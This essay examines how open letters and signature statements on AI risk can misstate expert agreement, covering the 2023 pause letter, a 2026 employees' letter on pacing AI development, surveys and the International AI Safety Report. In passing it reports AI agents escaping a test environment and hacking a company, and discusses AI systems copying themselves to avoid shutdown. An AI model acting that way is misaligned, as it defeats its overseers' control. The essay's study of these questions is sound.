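Some people objected to the wording. They disliked an ambiguous term, wanted a more rigorous sentence, or would have signed if it had mentioned the issue they cared about most. The organisers replied that almost every expert prefers slightly different wording, and that the public will only remember something short. They accepted that people had a good reason not to sign if the sentence didn't accurately capture their views. But they asked those people to consider whether the inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of showing the public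 what experts agreed on, since they could publish their reservations separately. Schneier published his within two days, but by then newspapers around the world had reported that experts feared extinction.

Other people objected to the policy. Some were comfortable giving a technical opinion but thought a policy position needed more deliberation. Some opposed a permanent ban or wanted a way to lift it, and others thought superintelligence was too attractive for governments to give up. The organisers answered that their text didn't call for a permanent ban, and that lawmakers can repeal any law once scientists and the public change their minds. They also pointed to human cloning as a technology with great strategic potential that countries have so far not pursued.

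These people probably didn't all agree with the statement. A researcher who thinks a ban would be desirable but unworkable disagrees substantially with anyone who wants governments to impose one. An organiser who counted her as a silent supporter would be overstating the support.

The remaining reasons were mostly about personal drawbacks. Some people didn't want public exposure, and some doubted that they counted as experts. Others wanted to save the AI safety community's limited political influence for a crisis. Those who already spoke out publicly saw little point in signing a simpler version of what they had said. The organisers argued that staying silent also does harm, because opponents can call a view fringe when nobody can point to a list of experts who hold it.

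### Asking people what they would sign

One commenter told these organisers that they should have started by writing to the researchers whose names they most wanted and asking what kind of statement each would be willing to sign. They could then have drafted a text that already had some support and revised it until the main objections were gone.

This is sensible advice, partly because, as the organisers pointed out, anyone who edits a signed statement has to ask every signer whether they endorse the new version. The answers would also show which objections better wording could fix and which would remain.

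Seeking as many signatures as possible favours weaker claims, much as an approval threshold does. An organiser with that aim will publish a sentence about priorities even if many of the people she asked would also have supported a conditional ban. Unless she publishes the anonymous totals for every version, nobody else will learn of that support.

### How signatures can spread, or fail to

People who fear the personal consequences of signing may feel safer if others have already signed. Sociologists describe such situations with threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have.

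Suppose ten researchers all agree with a sentence. Ana will sign even if nobody else has. Ben will sign once one other person has, Chloe once two have, and so on up to the tenth researcher, who waits for nine. Ana signs first, then Ben, then Chloe, until all ten have signed.

Now suppose that Ben is slightly more nervous and also needs to see two names before he signs. Ana signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the list stops at one. All ten researchers believe what they did before, and only Ben's nerve has changed, but an outsider would see a lone eccentric instead of a united group.

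An organiser who understood this could raise the total from one to ten by privately persuading Ben to sign early. With two names on the statement, Chloe would sign, and then so would everyone else.

The organisers of the 2023 statement similarly approached Hinton and other prominent experts first and published hundreds of names at once. Someone who would have hesitated to be the third signer could join a list that already had hundreds. Many people probably care more about who has signed than about how many, so a few respected names can attract more signers than a hundred unknown ones. This fits Roose's account, but that doesn't prove the later signers would have refused without Hinton.

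Signatures can only encourage others if people can see them. Around the time of the launch, one supporter complained that the Center had stopped adding new names at least a day before the public announcement. The supporter argued that many academics would find it more useful to learn who at their own university had signed than to see Hinton's name, because they might work with those people.

The people circulating the ban statement expected a similar all-or-nothing pattern. They guessed that they would get either fewer than about 100 signatures or more than about 300, though they admitted the numbers were made up. If so, a low total would be weak evidence of how many experts agreed with them.

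A high total can also mislead. In the example, all ten researchers agreed with the sentence from the start and differed only in courage. But the list would look the same if one of them had no firm opinion and signed because the other nine had, either because she took their names as evidence or because she didn't want to be the only one missing. An anonymous survey of what people think before they see any signatures would help tell these cases apart.

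### Conditional signatures

Organisers can also accept conditional signatures, so that nobody has to go first. A conditional signature is a promise to sign publicly if a stated condition is met, for example if at least 20 colleagues sign too. Those circulating the ban statement offered this option to people who didn't want to be alone in signing publicly.

In the stalled example, Ana would sign alone, Ben and Chloe each need two others to sign, and the remaining seven need from three to nine. Each of them tells the organiser this in confidence. She sees that if she published all ten names together, every signer would have nine others, which is enough for all of them. She publishes the full list, and the statement gets ten signatures instead of one, although nobody's requirement has changed.

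If the most nervous researcher had asked for 20 others, the organiser would leave him out and check again. Each of the other nine would have eight co-signers, and none of them needs more than eight, so she could publish nine names. In general, she starts with everyone and repeatedly removes anyone whose condition fails, until all the remaining conditions hold. This gives the largest list that keeps every promise. If nobody is left, she publishes nothing and nobody is exposed.

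The method also works when people name each other as a condition of signing. Two laboratory heads may each be willing to sign only if the other does, and neither will sign if both wait for the other to go first. An organiser who holds both promises can publish the two names together.

Everyone has to trust the organiser, who learns which people sympathise with the statement even if it never appears. A leak would expose the people who asked for protection, so a participant with a nervous employer may prefer that a lawyer or another outsider hold the promises to sign. The wording also has to stay fixed, because a promise to sign one version doesn't cover an edited one. An insincere supporter can please the organiser without risk by naming a condition she knows will never be met.

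## Longer open letters and what signers believe

Schneier overlooked a word in a 22-word sentence. A longer letter contains many more claims that signers can overlook or reject, but it also offers more reasons to sign, since one paragraph may persuade someone who dislikes the next. Some signers of two letters about slowing AI development, one from 2023 and one from 2026, explained their views, so readers can compare those views with the text they signed.

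### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* combined claims, questions and demands. It appealed to an Asilomar principle and claimed mainly that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build systems that even their creators couldn't understand, predict or reliably control.

The letter phrased the most alarming possibilities as questions, such as whether people should automate all the jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. A question commits a signer to less than a claim does. An economist who thinks AI will never be able to do every job can still agree that people shouldn't automate them all.

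The demands were more definite. The Institute wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The Institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

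*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Institute personally approached leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication, and that hundreds of them signed. The number of signatures passed 50,000 less than two months after publication. The Institute's early checks were evidently imperfect, since Yann LeCun's name appeared although he reportedly hadn't signed. The total also includes both experts the Institute invited and people who found the letter online.

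### What early signers told two students

Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why the early signers had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. People without time for an interview could fill in a form, which asked, among other things, whether they thought a moratorium was necessary and would happen. The interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them.

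Almost none of the signers interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several interviewees sympathised with the idea, and one struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month pause wouldn't have improved how people adopted a technology. Others thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates disagreed with both the demand and the reasons for it, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line".

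They signed anyway because they wanted to draw attention to a problem. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, and others wanted to alert the public. Only a few shared the Institute's focus on existential risk, while many more worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the concentration of power.

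The interviewees all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and that the free market couldn't be fully trusted with it, but this is a much weaker position than the letter's demand. When Struckman and Kupiec asked what should happen next, the answers ranged widely. James Koppel, a programming researcher, thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

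The study has weaknesses, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was coursework without peer review, about three quarters of the emails produced no contribution, and the sample leaned towards MIT. People with complicated reasons for signing may also have been more eager to talk than people who simply agreed. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after publication, when no lab had announced a pause, so some signers may have remembered their expectations as lower than they were. The study can't show what share of all signers wanted a pause, but it does show that some well-informed people signed the letter while rejecting its central demand, and that a reader couldn't have identified them from the list of signers.

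### "Pacing the Frontier", clause by clause

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the American government. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The request had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the request, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

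The letter opens with the claim that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that this is not guaranteed. Few people would disagree, but Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI thought the claim far too mild. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces his criticism. According to Soares, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it at once, and a joint statement about better commutes would look bad.

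The signers then make two claims about the near future. The first is that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Even a sceptic can accept this, because it only describes what the companies believe. The second is that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. This passes the exclusion test, because some serious people think such a loss of control is a fantasy. Soares called this part "solid".

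The next claim, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", is hedged by both "may" and "option". Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance that the world will ever need to slow down can agree that it may, and she can want the option without committing to use it.

The signers go on to say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. This helps explain why people would keep building something that frightens them. It also suits their employers, because it presents the problem as a lack of coordination rather than any one company's decisions. A critic who thinks a worried company should stop anyway could agree that the sentence describes the situation accurately, but probably wouldn't accept it as an excuse to continue.

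Finally, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. That excludes people who oppose any such effort. One of TheZvi's readers thought the request would fail because current American policy is not to give international bodies control over important decisions. But they don't name any tool, state what would justify using it or specify who would decide.

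The request also mentions "work already underway" to monitor new models. Soares read this as a pretence that the companies had matters under control. TheZvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which might find it easier to extend an existing policy.

### How the wording widened support

TheZvi, who endorsed the letter, credits its success to three drafting choices. The drafters asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier letters had "pause", and didn't spell out the full danger.

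Asking for preparation probably made the most difference. Dean Ball had objected to the 2025 superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition. By now at OpenAI, he signed this one, which called only for working out how a slowdown could operate. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so.

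"Pace" is harder to define, since pacing may involve slowing down but not stopping. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wrote beside her signature that people would need much more clarity about what "the ability to pace the frontier" meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic explained that to her, slowing down meant redirecting more of the industry's effort to safety rather than doing research and development more slowly, which a company could do without delaying any models.

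Journalists also read the request differently. CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), took it as a call to slow down. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* said it was not a call to pause. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". Business Standard's description is closest to the text.

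The signers want time to address "emerging risks", and one of Soares's complaints was about that phrase. He suspected that readers would think of models that break out of secure systems and hack companies, while the signers meant future AI that copies itself, builds its own factories and crushes humanity. If so, the phrase would reassure the public about a danger that the signers considered far worse than readers understood.

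The signers' comments suggest that Soares was only partly right, because signers also differ from one another. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed risks to safety, labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the most advanced models, but feared that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals. The phrase covers all of these worries, so a reader can't tell from a signature which of them a signer holds.

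TheZvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it. He thinks several different views of the risks each justify preparing to slow down, so signers needn't settle which view is right. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support one policy for different reasons. The defence works for "emerging risks", which concerns the reasons, but less well for "pace" and "tools", because people who mean different things by those words are supporting different policies.

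TheZvi also claims that the drafters couldn't have made the text stronger without losing signers. Soares had proposed saying that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control, and argued that "may" made such a sentence safe to sign. TheZvi liked that version better but thought "stop" would have put off many signers. He is probably right, given how many signers were wary of stopping, but neither had figures. The organisers could have asked a few dozen employees at each company which version they would sign.

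### What signers wrote beside their names

Signers could add a personal comment, and 70 had done so by the evening of launch day, according to a copy of the site that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. These comments, along with posts elsewhere, allow a partial follow-up test of whether signers think AI companies should slow down.

| Signer | View on slowing down |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" |
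| David Clyde, OpenAI | Fears every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Thinks the current pace isn't yet dangerous, but wants the option |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Calls pacing heavy-handed and thinks the world may never need it |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Thinks careless pacing could do more harm than good |
| Vie McCoy, OpenAI | "Not in favor of stopping", and promises to fight a permanent pause |

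The text therefore fails the follow-up test on whether to slow down soon, but it does better on the question the signers were asked. All six can support working out in advance how a slowdown would operate. Sawyer signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, also describes the letter as preparation.

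The signers also agree less about who should be in charge. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Surraco considered voluntary commitments inadequate and wanted binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he feared both regulations that favour big companies and governments with access to such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed partly to encourage designs that wouldn't let one party own the future. These four would probably disagree about a proposal for a single international agency with control over large computing centres.

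Only about 6 per cent of signers had commented, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. They also aren't fully comparable with the 2023 interviews. No commenter wrote anything like Vardi's remark about disagreeing with almost every line. The narrower request may have matched people's beliefs better, but commenters whose names and employers would appear beside their comments also had more reason to be polite about the text than people talking to a student.

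### The employers' part in the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic went slightly further and mentioned "the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google didn't immediately reply.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If so, the letter is weaker evidence of what staff would have demanded by themselves, though this doesn't mean they disagreed with it. The company's influence may also explain why no clause criticises a company.

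Altman also said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training of its own models. A company under intense competitive pressure had thus stopped some work without an international agreement, which shows that companies have more room to act alone than a quick reading of the letter might suggest. This doesn't refute the signers, because a company that pauses to repair its security can expect to resume, while one that slows down for everyone's sake may fall behind permanently.

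On 4 September, New York state lawmakers asked for more in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on all the leading labs to "immediately establish" a pacing framework that the labs would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. This is close to what Schulman had hoped for. A company that endorsed the July text could still refuse, arguing that it had asked Washington to develop the tools first, or agree, arguing that it had already accepted the need for them.

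### Four per cent of whom?

Whether more than a thousand signatures is a lot depends on how many people could have signed. On launch day, Andrew Trask searched the list for three companies' names and divided the number of matches for each by the number of staff he found on LinkedIn. TheZvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
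| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and a text search can count someone twice if a company's name appears in both their job title and their employer's name. The Google row is less reliable still, because its signers include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security executive in Google's cloud business, but 10,219 is far below Google's total headcount. The true share is lower if everyone at Google could sign, and the share for DeepMind alone is unknown.

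The right denominator also depends on the question. An estimate of what AI researchers think should leave out salespeople and recruiters, some of whom signed. TheZvi points out that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed. The list of names doesn't show how many people were asked. If the organisers had approached only 2,000 of the 26,259 employees and all 1,095 signatures came from that group, 55 per cent of those asked would have agreed, compared with 4 per cent if they had approached everyone.

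An employee who hasn't signed may disagree with the letter, or may be afraid, busy or unaware of it. In an earlier open letter, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. In akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24 per cent) are anonymous. Others may have been too nervous to sign even anonymously.

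Pressure can also lead people to sign. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, an employee might sign to please her managers or because everyone on her team had. That could explain part of Anthropic's higher share, but so could genuine concern, since people worried about AI may be more likely to work there. The percentages can't separate these explanations.

Declining to sign one letter also reveals little about whether someone will sign the next, and it is not reliable evidence that they are unconcerned. Meyer observed in 2023 that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter in March signed the one-sentence extinction statement at the end of May.

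### Signatures compared with surveys

A survey of researchers starts with a list of people to ask and lets them disagree, and these two features matter more than the number of replies. The 2022 survey of language researchers reached a share of its field barely larger than the share of staff who signed in Trask's count. But unlike signers, its respondents could answer no, so readers can see how their opinions divided.

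A random survey would narrow the possible level of support among staff more than the signatures do, even if many people did not reply. Suppose a pollster chooses 400 of the 26,259 employees at random and asks whether they support the request in *Pacing the Frontier*. If 240 reply and 168 of them say yes, support among respondents is 70 per cent. Support in the whole sample could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if the other 160 are all opposed, to 82 per cent, if they are all in favour. Chance in choosing the 400 adds roughly five percentage points of uncertainty either way. If every signer in Trask's count supports the request, the signatures alone are consistent with any level of support among staff from 4 to 100 per cent.

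The pollster could also narrow the range by following up with people who hadn't replied. Such a poll would be useful now because the survey of language researchers and the 2023 survey of experts on safety practices at AI companies both predate the rapid progress in automated AI research that prompted the 2026 letter. The two surveys are useful examples of method, but they aren't evidence of what researchers now think about slowing down.

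People who answer a survey anonymously risk nothing, so they may support a slowdown they would never defend in front of their managers. A named signature is better evidence of what a person will support in public. Signatures also let colleagues find each other, which is what Schulman meant when he wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

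But Klingner's hope depends on what the others want, and the comments show that some of them don't want to slow down, at least not yet. An employee who sees 1,134 names learns that many colleagues want tools for pacing, but she could still misjudge them by concluding that they all want to use those tools now. The questions that Struckman and Kupiec put to the 2023 signers would have helped to prevent this. They asked signers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the letter reflected their own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether the signers were largely united. An organiser could put the same three questions on the page where people sign.

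## Procedures that publish disagreement

Organisers of a signature statement can find out how far the signers disagree by asking them a few questions. Some groups include the disagreement in their main result, so readers get a range of views instead of one agreed position.

### Who decides the wording of the International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

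The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The rules gave Bengio the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. An advisory panel, nominated by the governments at Bletchley and by the United Nations, commented on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat first had to look for consensus within the panel. If they couldn't find it, he decided. Panel members then saw a near-final version, and those who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

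Bengio and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for the 2026 edition. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel, now with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, commented on a combined draft, as did senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate".

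Panel members have no veto, unlike the governments that approve climate summaries line by line. A nominee who dislikes a sentence must persuade the writers or settle for a note of dissent. The writers can therefore keep a sentence that one government finds awkward, but readers have to trust the chair much more. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) complained in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the British government had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government (2025) says the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures.

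The choice of chair matters under such a rule, and Bengio has taken sides. He signed the pause letter and both one-sentence statements, and he helped convene the dialogues that produced the Beijing red lines. But his senior advisers in 2026 included people who disagree with him, such as Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a critique of the 2023 extinction statement.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". According to its disclaimer, the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of the chair. A journalist would therefore be mistaken to write that over 100 experts endorsed a particular sentence in it.

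### What "some experts" tells a reader

The 2026 edition's section on losing control of AI contains both a range of views and something close to a consensus sentence. Some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because they could be so severe. The near-consensus sentence calls loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

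The range shows that some of the hundred experts are fairly confident that it won't happen, whereas someone who read only the consensus sentence might think they were all unsure. This difference matters to a government deciding what research to fund. If everyone is unsure, more evidence of almost any kind may help, but if confident people contradict each other, somebody needs to find out which evidence they interpret differently. Bengio and colleagues partly do this by tracing the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

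The range also passes the exclusion test, because it contradicts both the claim that no serious expert believes in such scenarios and the claim that all of them do. Its weakness is the word "some", which could mean 5 or 95 per cent of experts, so the sentence would stay true even if half of them changed sides.

The same edition also gives figures for a disagreement among forecasters. In a pilot study, they estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting all sorts of events. Estimates rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

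Even figures can hide a split. If five of eleven experts say 1 per cent, one says 20 and five say 90, the median is 20 per cent, the same as if all eleven had said 20. A mean can mislead too. If nine of ten experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 91, the mean is 10 per cent, although nobody believes anything close to that. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks a mean probability above 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The definition of catastrophe was also broad, since $100 billion in damage was enough. A chart with one dot per expert would show any split in the answers and take up little more room.

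### A panel's chapters beside its community's answers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its panel's opinions alongside those of other researchers. Teams of researchers led by Francesca Rossi wrote the 17 chapters of *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), which cover subjects such as reasoning, ethics and safety, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The chapters also report a community survey answered by 475 people, about two thirds of them academics.

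Seventy-six per cent of survey respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to fully control such systems. A panel that had to agree on one sentence about AGI would probably have written that developers should pursue it responsibly. The survey shows that a substantial minority did not oppose a halt.

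The number of replies alone doesn't give a response rate, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The 76 per cent also reflects opinion from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has improved a great deal since. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems solved under 2 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when it appeared in 2024. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

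This doesn't settle whether the 76 per cent were right, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and what counts as scaling up. Bengio and colleagues explain that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Two respondents who gave the same answer in the survey could now disagree about whether it was right, because one regards these techniques as current approaches on a larger scale and the other regards them as something new.

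Bengio and colleagues also quote a forecast that is much easier to check because it specifies a test, a score and a date. Experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030. Given GPT-6 Astra's result on much harder problems, this forecast was almost certainly far too cautious.

### Opponents who looked for questions that would change their minds

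In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree "jointly design decisive tests", as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Such tests are difficult to design when the dispute is about the year 2100, because nobody can wait for the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The "concerned" group were experts in the field, and the "sceptical" group were mostly superforecasters. The two groups discussed the arguments for weeks and looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

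To compare possible cruxes, each participant gave conditional forecasts, estimating the risk if the answer to a question turned out to be yes and again if it turned out to be no. For example, two invented participants might consider whether testers will find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk if no | Risk now |
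|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 50% | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Sceptical participant | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the concerned participant, half of 28 plus half of 12 is 20. A "yes" would raise both participants' estimates, the sceptic's about eightfold, but it would also widen the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 27. A "no" would narrow the gap to 12. A question can therefore be important to both sides without bringing them closer together.

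The real groups barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from about 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. One of the best cruxes they found was much like the question in the example. The researchers calculated that learning its answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

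The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of their dispute was about how soon something terrible might happen and how bad it would be. Most of these 22 people might have signed a joint statement that AI may gravely harm humanity in the long run, but readers would not have learned from it that the two groups' estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than 150.

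The Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so 20 per cent isn't an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. With only 22 people, one or two different recruits could also have shifted the medians. The study does show that these participants still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments at length, so a lack of discussion can't explain it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration in its subtitle.

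The data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include each participant's conditional forecasts, with the participant's camp and an alias, so readers can check the calculations. An AI convening could publish its votes in the same form. Readers could then see whether the same few people had rejected every item, though in a small group they might guess who was behind an alias.

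The answers date from 2023, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The question about AI systems that evade shutdown now looks less remote. The Institute could ask the same people to forecast again and see whether the sceptics changed their forecasts as much as they had said they would.

### Written dissents and published votes

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a section called "Differing views". Ireland's representative, whom the report lists as Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used his right to dissent. According to Pouget and colleagues, he was concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative".

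This told readers little more than that at least one adviser was unhappy. A dissent about tone doesn't identify a false claim, so nobody can reply to it or investigate it. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no separate section for differing views.

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote a far more useful dissent in 1986, as a member of the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. By his own account, he threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included his appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote there that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. An agreed sentence that the risk was "low but significant" would have hidden both the size of the disagreement and who was on each side.

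Published votes show how many people disagree, which one person's dissent can't. In December 2020 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration voted on whether the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Seventeen members voted yes, four voted no and one abstained. Some of those who didn't vote yes explained that they were worried about the shortage of data on 16- and 17-year-olds. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that almost a quarter of the experts doubted the vaccine. Support would probably have been higher if the agency had asked separately about adults. Readers therefore need the reasons as well as the totals, and drafters need them even more, because they can still split the question into parts.

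The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council try to reach consensus on the whole of a United Nations report on AI. The council could approve the report by a two-thirds majority, and could amend the wording if two thirds supported each change. The proposal also provides for notes of dissenting opinions.

Every amendment could pass even if no member supported all of them, as with the Asilomar principles. The final vote guards against this because two thirds must also accept the whole report.

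The right to dissent also changes the bargaining. If a reluctant government can publish a dissent, the others don't have to soften "block" to "manage" to get its agreement, and readers can see who disagreed. But a government that can only publish a dissent has less influence over the text than one that can veto it, and a government that expects to lose may prefer not to take part.

### The costs of a divided text

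A text that presents several positions takes longer to read than one that presents a single position. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) is 221 pages long, while the 2023 extinction statement is 22 words. The longer text also takes longer to write. The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the attack on Hugging Face seven months later.

Few people will read a 221-page report, so most learn about it from someone who has picked out one point. Computer Weekly led its coverage of the interim version with the disagreement among experts. That was accurate, but a reader who stopped at the headline would have missed what the experts agreed on.

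Opponents can also quote a dissent and ignore the rest. Even Pouget and colleagues, who mostly admired the interim report, listed the Irish complaint among the process's limitations three months later. In 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." A company that opposes AI regulation could use a single footnote to create doubt in the same way, so a group that publishes dissents should state how many people support each one.

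### How people respond to united and divided experts

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Messages about a scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but moved their own beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. An organiser who gives up informative content to achieve unanimity may therefore be sacrificing a lot for a small gain in persuasion.

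Disagreement tends to reduce trust and support. In a survey experiment, *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less willing to back environmental measures. But the effect depends on the kind of doubt. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed the experiments in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* and found that reports of conflict between experts generally had negative effects, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, had either no effect or a positive one. This suggests that "experts' estimates range from 8 to 20 per cent" may do less damage than "experts are at odds", although both describe a disagreement.

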